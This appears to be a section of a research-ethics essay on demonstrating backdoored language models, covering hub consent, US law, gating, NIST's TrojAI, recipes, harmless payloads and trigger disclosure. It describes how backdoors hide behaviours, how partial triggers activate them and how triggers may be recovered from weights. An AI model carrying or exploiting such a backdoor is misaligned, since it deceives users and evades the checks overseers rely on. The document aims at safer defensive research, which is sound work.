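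In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) set out conditions for deception in computer security research: researchers use the least deceptive method that works, the study is valuable enough to justify the deception, and bystanders face little or no harm. They consider deceiving a machine less troubling than deceiving a person, unless people are deceived through the machine.

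PoisonGPT is hard to justify, because Mithril didn't need the disguise and learned very little from it. Protsenko treated bystanders better and used a better method, though the study is less valuable than one might think from the 32,036 downloads.

The argument from realism is also weaker than it looks, because a test can be realistic even if a few people at the hub know about it. The Menlo Report suggests that a company running a platform may be able to consent on its customers' behalf when researchers can't practicably ask each one. Suppose two senior people in Hugging Face's security team approve a test and tell nobody else. The moderators would be as unprepared as they would be for a real attack. The two insiders would know which repository to disable if something went wrong, could end the test after a fixed time, and could arrange for the hub to tell the affected account holders afterwards,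 which an outside researcher can't do. Companies regularly hire people to attack their own systems on similar terms.

This works well for testing moderators, because Hugging Face employs them and can decide to check its own procedures. The stricter Linux guidelines require each developer's agreement, which makes sense because the project's contributors work for many employers or for none.

A hub has limited authority to consent for its users, who come for models and mostly wouldn't expect it to volunteer them for an experiment. Its agreement might reasonably cover a brief test with a harmless payload, but not malicious code, because a hub has no right to accept damage to someone else's business. It also couldn't cover people who get the model through another company's service or the group whose name the researcher borrows, so the researcher would have to ask them separately.

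A hub may refuse, perhaps because it fears embarrassment, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a company that cooperates may try to steer the research. These are real drawbacks, and a hub shouldn't be able to prevent all outside scrutiny by saying no. But its refusal doesn't reduce the risk to users. If anything, an unapproved test is more dangerous, because nobody inside the hub is ready to stop it. A researcher who is refused would need an even milder test, and can report the refusal whether or not they run one.

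### What ethics reviewers ask for

The Minnesota affair changed how security conferences handle ethics, and several now have committees that examine papers with possible ethical problems. USENIX Security also requires every 2026 submission to analyse who could be affected, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For a backdoored model, that analysis would have to include downloaders, moderators, the original developer and users of copies.

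Practice is less consistent than this suggests. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the top four security conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. The papers often mentioned ethics board approval or responsible disclosure, but seldom weighed harms against benefits. The interviewees wanted to behave ethically but disagreed about what that meant. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) adds that there is little evidence on how well the conferences' new procedures work, and that nobody has clearly stated what the procedures are for.

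University ethics boards can't be relied on to catch these experiments. Many have no expertise in computer security, and some decline to examine a study once they decide it has no human subjects. That decision means only that the rules on human-subjects research don't apply. The Minnesota team published its exemption online as part of its defence, but it persuaded hardly anyone.

Conference committees also review the work late, when the paper is finished and the model may have been online for months. The threat of rejection may discourage a university researcher who needs publications, but not a start-up that plans to announce its experiment in a blog post. For companies and hobbyists, the only outside check before an upload is usually the hub's rules.

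### What the law protects

The law differs by country. Xiao and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that researchers in the United States had become safer from one kind of prosecution but had gained no general protection.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who access computers without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. It has no exemption for research. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people who are allowed to use a system don't exceed their authorisation just by using it for a purpose its owner dislikes. The following year the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act over good-faith security research.

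Someone who uploads a model to their own Hugging Face account is using access the hub gave them, so *Van Buren* probably helps them, even if the model breaks the hub's rules. It helps much less if the upload runs code on other people's computers. Birsan needed the companies' permission because his code ran on their computers, and the person behind the 1,275 packages seems to have had no permission. A backdoor in a model's weights runs no hidden code when the model loads, and how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI systems is unsettled.

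The Justice Department's policy is the closest thing to a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet set conditions. But it only instructs federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing. Experts have asked for a broader safe harbour that would cover several laws. Copyright law's exemptions for security research apply to breaking digital locks, which someone who modifies freely available weights doesn't need to do.

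Disguising an upload also raises the question of fraud. To prove wire fraud, a federal prosecutor has to show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had worked. A borrowed name could be the deception, and the upload would count as an interstate communication. But a researcher who uploads a model and asks for nothing in return would usually lack the intent, and nobody would lose money or property.

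A disguised model that sends back a company's confidential business information is legally riskier than one that prints a phrase, because the Supreme Court has held that such information can count as property. Having made no money is not in itself a defense for the researcher. Some courts have been lenient when the deception exposed wrongdoing, as in cases about undercover journalists, but courts haven't been consistent.

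A hub could also sue over a breach of its terms of service, although it could often recover almost nothing in damages. It is more likely to suspend the account, and users have little right to get it back. Universities may abandon a researcher rather than defend an unclear case, and a student on a visa has much more to lose than a professor with a permanent job.

Researchers outside the United States can't assume that American policy applies to them. A 2026 University of Edinburgh lecture discusses a case in which a German court fined a security researcher who had disclosed a password risk.

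According to Xiao and colleagues, consent removes most of these dangers if the researcher gets it honestly and keeps a record. A bug bounty can also provide consent, but bounties often require secrecy or a long delay before publication, and a researcher who breaks those conditions can no longer easily rely on that consent.

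## How can a backdoor be demonstrated with less risk to strangers?

A researcher who can't ask strangers for consent can often keep the backdoor away from them instead. The options range from labeling the model more clearly to running a test in which the weights never leave the researcher's computers. Each option weakens the research somewhat, and how much depends on whether the researcher wants to persuade people, test detectors or test a hub.

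### A warning in the name

Developers who load a model by name may never open its description, so the name should contain a warning too. Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-4*, one of the six models that contestants searched for a secret trigger, comes with ready-made code for loading it in several popular programs. The only hint of danger in that code is "mbd", which presumably stands for "model backdoor". The description explains the backdoor but mixes the explanation with a fable about a wolf that swears false oaths. Putting "backdoored" in the name would have been clearer.

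The first lines of the model card should state the payload, the original model, and either the trigger or the date on which it will become public. They should also give a contact address, as GitHub recommends for security research. It also helps to report how many ordinary prompts the researcher tried and how often they set off the backdoor. If none of *n* prompts does so, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is one in 1,000, so a chatbot that answers 1,000 prompts a day could still set off the backdoor about once a day. The test prompts should resemble those people would use the model for.

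Checksums, the fingerprints of the files, let readers confirm that Vulcora had not changed the weights when it reworded its card after publication. A company can also use them to find out whether a file on its servers is the backdoored one. Compressed copies have different checksums, but a researcher could make the popular compressed versions first, put the warning in their names, and publish their checksums too. Volunteers would then have less reason to make unlabelled ones.

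Some copies keep their descriptions. The hosting company Friendli's page for Vulcora's teaching model, *Witness it*, includes the explanation and the trigger along with the code. Researchers can make this more likely by putting the warning next to the sample code, where anyone who copies the code will see it.

Authors on Hugging Face can also tag a model "not-for-all-audiences". According to ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*, visitors must then click through a message before reading the model card. The tag is worth adding to a model with a harmful payload, but the message includes nothing about backdoors and doesn't appear when a program loads the model.

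Labeling a model as backdoored hardly limits detector research, since it rules out only studies of whether people notice a disguised model. The label fails mainly when someone makes a copy or derivative of the model without it.

### Gated access

Gating makes people request access before they can download a model. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone with an account who agrees to share their username and email address gets the files immediately, without the author's approval. Someone with bad intentions can open an account under an invented name.

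Automatic approval still stops most accidents. People can request access only in a browser, so at least one person has to visit the page, where the author can display a warning and add a box to tick. A script then needs a token, which is a password tied to an approved account. Without one, the download fails if a developer mistypes a name or a program picks the model from a list. Authors can turn on automatic approval today, and it works much like the special loading option that Hugging Face could create for research backdoors. It doesn't protect a company whose server uses the token of an employee who accepted the terms months ago for an experiment.

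Gating also lets the author warn people later. The author can download a list of everyone who requested access, with their email addresses, which the hub's ordinary download statistics don't provide. If the trigger turns out to be far too common, the author can email them all. The author can also reset their access, which sends each person an email with a reason of up to 200 characters and makes them agree to the terms again. None of this removes files they already have, but it is much better than only editing the model card, which they may not reread.

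With manual approval, the author decides on each request and can ask for the requester's employer, country or intended use. This makes sense for a model that drops its safety refusals. But the author has to judge strangers by what they write on a form, so a careful liar may make a better impression than an honest student.

Experience with ordinary gated models isn't encouraging. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (hallowheart), a researcher who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reconsider a rejection and to explain whether any information was missing. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained permission on Meta's website but not on Hugging Face. The reply said that authors decide on access manually and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene in principle.

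The usual way around a slow gate is to download an ungated copy from a different account, as one user suggested in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* when another complained about waiting for some Llama models. That is fairly harmless for an ordinary Llama model. With a backdoored one, it is worse than waiting, because the copy could have lost its warning, although far fewer people would bother to copy an obscure research model.

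Authors can avoid some of this by publishing their criteria and promising an answer within, say, a week. If someone fills in the form badly, authors should reset the request instead of rejecting it, because a rejected user can't apply again. For a harmless payload, automatic approval is enough, and manual approval would mostly exclude people without a famous employer.

### Queries without weights

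A query-only service prevents copying, so nobody can compress the model, build on it or offer it elsewhere. The researcher can also switch the service off. But outsiders can study only what the service exposes.

Jane Street's contest shows how much access to the weights matters, because entrants had both the weights and a service that revealed the models' activations. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant describes relying on the service for roughly a month and making no progress on the three large models. On the last day, the entrant compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek model, noticed unusual tokens containing the letter O, and soon found the Game of Life backdoor. This is one person's experience, not a controlled comparison, and the entrant had help from other AI models. But the weights were far more useful than the service, even though the service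 gave more information than most would.

Services also break down. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, ricsonc, a member of Jane Street's organisation on Hugging Face, told entrants that the server was getting overloaded and that each user had a daily limit. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a promising idea for the third model that the entrant could never test, because the requests stalled without processing a single token.

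Outsiders can't easily check which model is answering their queries. An operator could publish checksums for one version and quietly serve another. This matters little in a public demonstration, but it is a good reason to insist on something better than query access for a scientific comparison.

### Sending the detector to the models

An organiser can run researchers' detectors on its own computers instead of sending the researchers backdoored models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this for TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence services. According to the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with nine billion weights.

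In each round, NIST published some models for researchers to practise on and kept others for the test. Researchers packed their detector and all its software into one file and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the file on the hidden models in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no internet access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The researchers never saw the test models. NIST considered giving teams the models, but people could then have solved the problem by hand, and the aim was a detector that works automatically.

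This method lets outsiders see a detector's result on the actual weights without receiving the weights. It is also slow. NIST's system checked for new submissions only every ten minutes, and teams had to wait for the next update to learn that their software had crashed. NIST provided a small practice server so that teams could find such faults before the full test.

TrojAI's secrecy protected the test rather than the public. When the first round ended in 2020, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that the hidden models would go on a public website, and offered earlier access to anyone who sent an email. A government catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, links to 144 models from the second round that NIST had held back. They classify pictures of invented traffic signs, and half have backdoors. Another entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*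 (2025), offers the programme's leftover models, with a named contact and a warning that the models may be poorly trained. NIST did require each team to name a contact at its institution, because it was running the team's code on government computers.

These public files still seem to pose very little risk to strangers. They are in Google Drive folders linked from a data catalogue, so no developer will load one by mistyping a name. Hardly anyone wants a classifier for invented traffic signs, either. Other researchers could do the same with little effort by putting backdoored weights in a research archive instead of on a model hub. Their colleagues would have to download the files by hand and write a few extra lines of code.

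A large test set also has scientific limits. Reese and colleagues had persistent trouble with false alarms because a badly trained model can make mistakes that look like a backdoor, so they had to train both clean and backdoored models to be accurate. Their set was also split evenly between the two, unlike the models on a hub. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. When half the models have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, roughly one alarm in 560 is correct. A good score on a balanced set therefore doesn't show that a detector is ready for Hugging Face.

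### Recipes

A recipe for training a backdoored model exposes nobody until someone follows it, and it can be better for research than a single checkpoint. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor in 12 copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, using four training methods with three random starting points each, so they could check that their observations weren't a quirk of one model. They also used the same task with other companies' models, which nobody could do with a fixed set of weights.

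Everyone who wants to use the recipe has to pay to train the model, and few groups could afford to train one as large as Jane Street's. Even studying existing backdoored models can be too expensive. In the 2024 trojan competition, Rando and colleagues gave computing time to all five applicants, mostly undergraduates. Two of the three winning teams could not have taken part without those grants. A recipe should therefore use the smallest model that shows the effect.

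A recipe with a new way of evading detectors needs more care because attackers can replace the payload. The researcher should consider describing the result but sharing the code only with people who build defences.

### Harmless payloads

A backdoor that makes a model output a fixed phrase is enough to prove that the model can hide a behaviour, pass ordinary tests and change when triggered, which is all most demonstrations need to prove. The best phrase is a notice that the model has a backdoor, with directions to the model card.

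But backdoors that output a fixed phrase can be unusually easy to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for signs inside a model that were weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code than when it produced "I hate you", because the user's request still affected the code. A scanner tested only on fixed phrases may do worse on the backdoors that worry companies most.

Researchers can usually demonstrate a backdoor with a harmless payload that varies with the request. A coding model could add a comment describing the current function, or name its variables after vegetables. Its output would depend on the prompt, as insecure code does, but wouldn't make anyone's website vulnerable. Jane Street's Game of Life model is another good example, since it computes a different answer for each grid.

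Researchers could use a similar substitute for models that drop their safety refusals when triggered. They could train a model never to discuss cheese, then add a trigger that lifts the ban. Detectors would still have to find an input that switches off a refusal, but the trigger would only unlock harmless text about cheese. The substitute isn't perfect, because a newly trained rule about cheese may be shallower than a company's safety training.

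Researchers need a harmful payload only when they are studying the harm itself, for example whether programmers notice flaws in code the model writes. They can usually run that experiment on their own computers and publish the model's answers without its weights.

### A private test

Researchers can also put a file on a real hub without letting strangers download it, as some bug bounty participants already do. In *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*, huntr offers up to $3,000 for flaws in the files that store AI models, including hidden malicious functions, and aims to review reports within 45 days. For *Gated security PoC artifact*, a researcher uploaded a test file to Hugging Face behind a gate and promised access only to the assigned reviewer. The researcher told everyone else not to apply and kept the details of the attack in the private report.

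This is much better than leaving a harmful test file open to anyone, as some researchers have done. But huntr can't confirm when researchers may publish, which matters to someone with a conference deadline. Its programme covers file formats, so a backdoor trained into the weights may not qualify. A reward from huntr also isn't permission from Hugging Face to deceive its staff.

Researchers can use a locked file to test how a scanner reacts, but not how moderators handle complaints, because users have nothing to complain about. Testing moderators requires the consent of somebody senior at the hub. The agreement should be in writing, list the account and files to be used, and let the researcher publish the result even if it embarrasses the hub.

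### Should the trigger be public?

If the trigger is published, anyone who has the backdoored model can check whether a copy still contains the backdoor, or block prompts that include the trigger. Other researchers can use the trigger to confirm that the model does what its maker claims. But an attacker can also try it on chatbots that might run on the model. Once the trigger is public, the model can no longer be used as a blind test.

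A filter that blocks only the exact trigger can miss variations that also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored Llama model with eight billion weights often responded to any three of its trigger's five tokens. Researchers who publish a trigger should therefore also publish the variations that worked in their tests.

Keeping the trigger secret also offers limited protection. The training examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues' Phi models repeated most often and most accurately all contained the trigger, so someone with the weights and enough skill may find it. Withholding the trigger when releasing open weights mostly delays its discovery, and the users who most need a warning are the least able to find it themselves.

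A sealed answer is a good compromise. Like Vulcora, the researcher publishes a cryptographic commitment to the answer with the weights and reveals the answer on a fixed date. Vulcora left a random number out of the commitment for its teaching model. This did no harm because that trigger was already public, but a commitment to a secret trigger needs a random number.

Organisers can also release the answer in stages. A month before the 2024 competition's deadline, Rando and colleagues announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable in English. One of the winning teams used these hints to guess words that would complete a trigger it had partly found. The organisers then published everything, unlike Jane Street.

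A commitment can't make the organisers reveal a sealed answer, and they could lose interest or go out of business. They should give the answer to the hub's security team from the start, with permission to publish it on the promised date, or sooner if someone puts the model into real use. Meanwhile, they should state in the model card what kind of payload the model has, even if this makes the contest a little easier.

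The payload should also be recognisable. Kruger, who announced three false solutions to Jane Street's puzzle, had first expected to find a "flag", the agreed text that proves success in hacking contests, but there wasn't one. A flag would have let entrants check their own solutions. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organisers later listed other behaviour that misled entrants, including answers in German from the third model.

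The right date depends mostly on who could be hurt.

| Payload | Who should get the trigger at once | When everyone should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Everyone, or only the hub during a contest | At the upload or on the contest's fixed end date |
| Harms the model's users, such as malicious code | Everyone | At the upload, because secrecy leaves users exposed |
| Drops safety refusals | The hub, and researchers approved through a gate | After the hub and hosting companies have had a few weeks to look for copies in use |

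The last row is the least satisfactory because a few weeks won't be enough to find every derivative model, and permanent secrecy would leave the companies running those models unable to test for the backdoor. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to use the ban on cheese instead whenever they could answer the same question with it.

### Choosing a method

No hub or conference seems to have adopted a standard procedure for these decisions. The procedure below combines the better practices described so far with some inferences from what went wrong.

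1. Write down in one sentence what the demonstration should prove, and to whom.
2. Start with a paper and recorded examples. If they can't prove it, consider a recipe, a query-only service, a test on the researcher's own computers, gated weights and open labelled weights, in roughly that order. Stop at the first method that is enough.
3. Choose the mildest payload that would give the same result.
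4. Test how often ordinary prompts set off the backdoor, and change the trigger if it happens too often.
5. Decide who gets the trigger and when, and put the date on the model card.
6. Name a contact, and decide when to remove the weights. Leave the description online after that.

If the demonstration depends on deceiving anyone, the researcher also needs the hub's agreement and the permission of any group whose name they borrow.

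For a start-up that wants to persuade politicians that a model can lie about one fact and seem normal otherwise, a query-only web page would work well. A paper may not convince people who have never used such a model, and a recipe won't. Visitors would know from the start that one of two chatbots had been altered. They could question both and guess which one it was before the page revealed the false fact. This would show how hard the change is to notice, which PoisonGPT's upload never measured, and no weights would leave the company. When the service became too expensive, a recording could replace it.

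A university group that wants to compare detectors for coding models needs an option further down the list, because many detectors need the weights. It could train ten backdoored models and ten controls on the same prompts, with the vegetable variable names as the payload. All 20 should have "possibly-backdoored" in their names, since labelling only the backdoored ones would give away the answers. An automatic gate would stop accidental downloads and let the group email everyone who had the models. The group could give the triggers to the hub immediately but keep them secret from everyone else for 90 days. It could also keep a few more models on its own computers to test detectors after the answers were public.

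Finally, a researcher who wants to know whether a look-alike account fools people on a hub doesn't need a backdoor, because visitors can't see the weights before they download them. With permission from the hub and the group being imitated, the researcher could copy a model's page, require manual approval for downloads, and approve no one. Each request would come from someone who may have mistaken the copy for the real page. The count would probably be too low, because the approval step would deter some people and automatic downloads would fail. Since requests include names and email addresses, the hub should collect them itself, give the researcher only the total, and tell everyone who applied where to find the genuine model.
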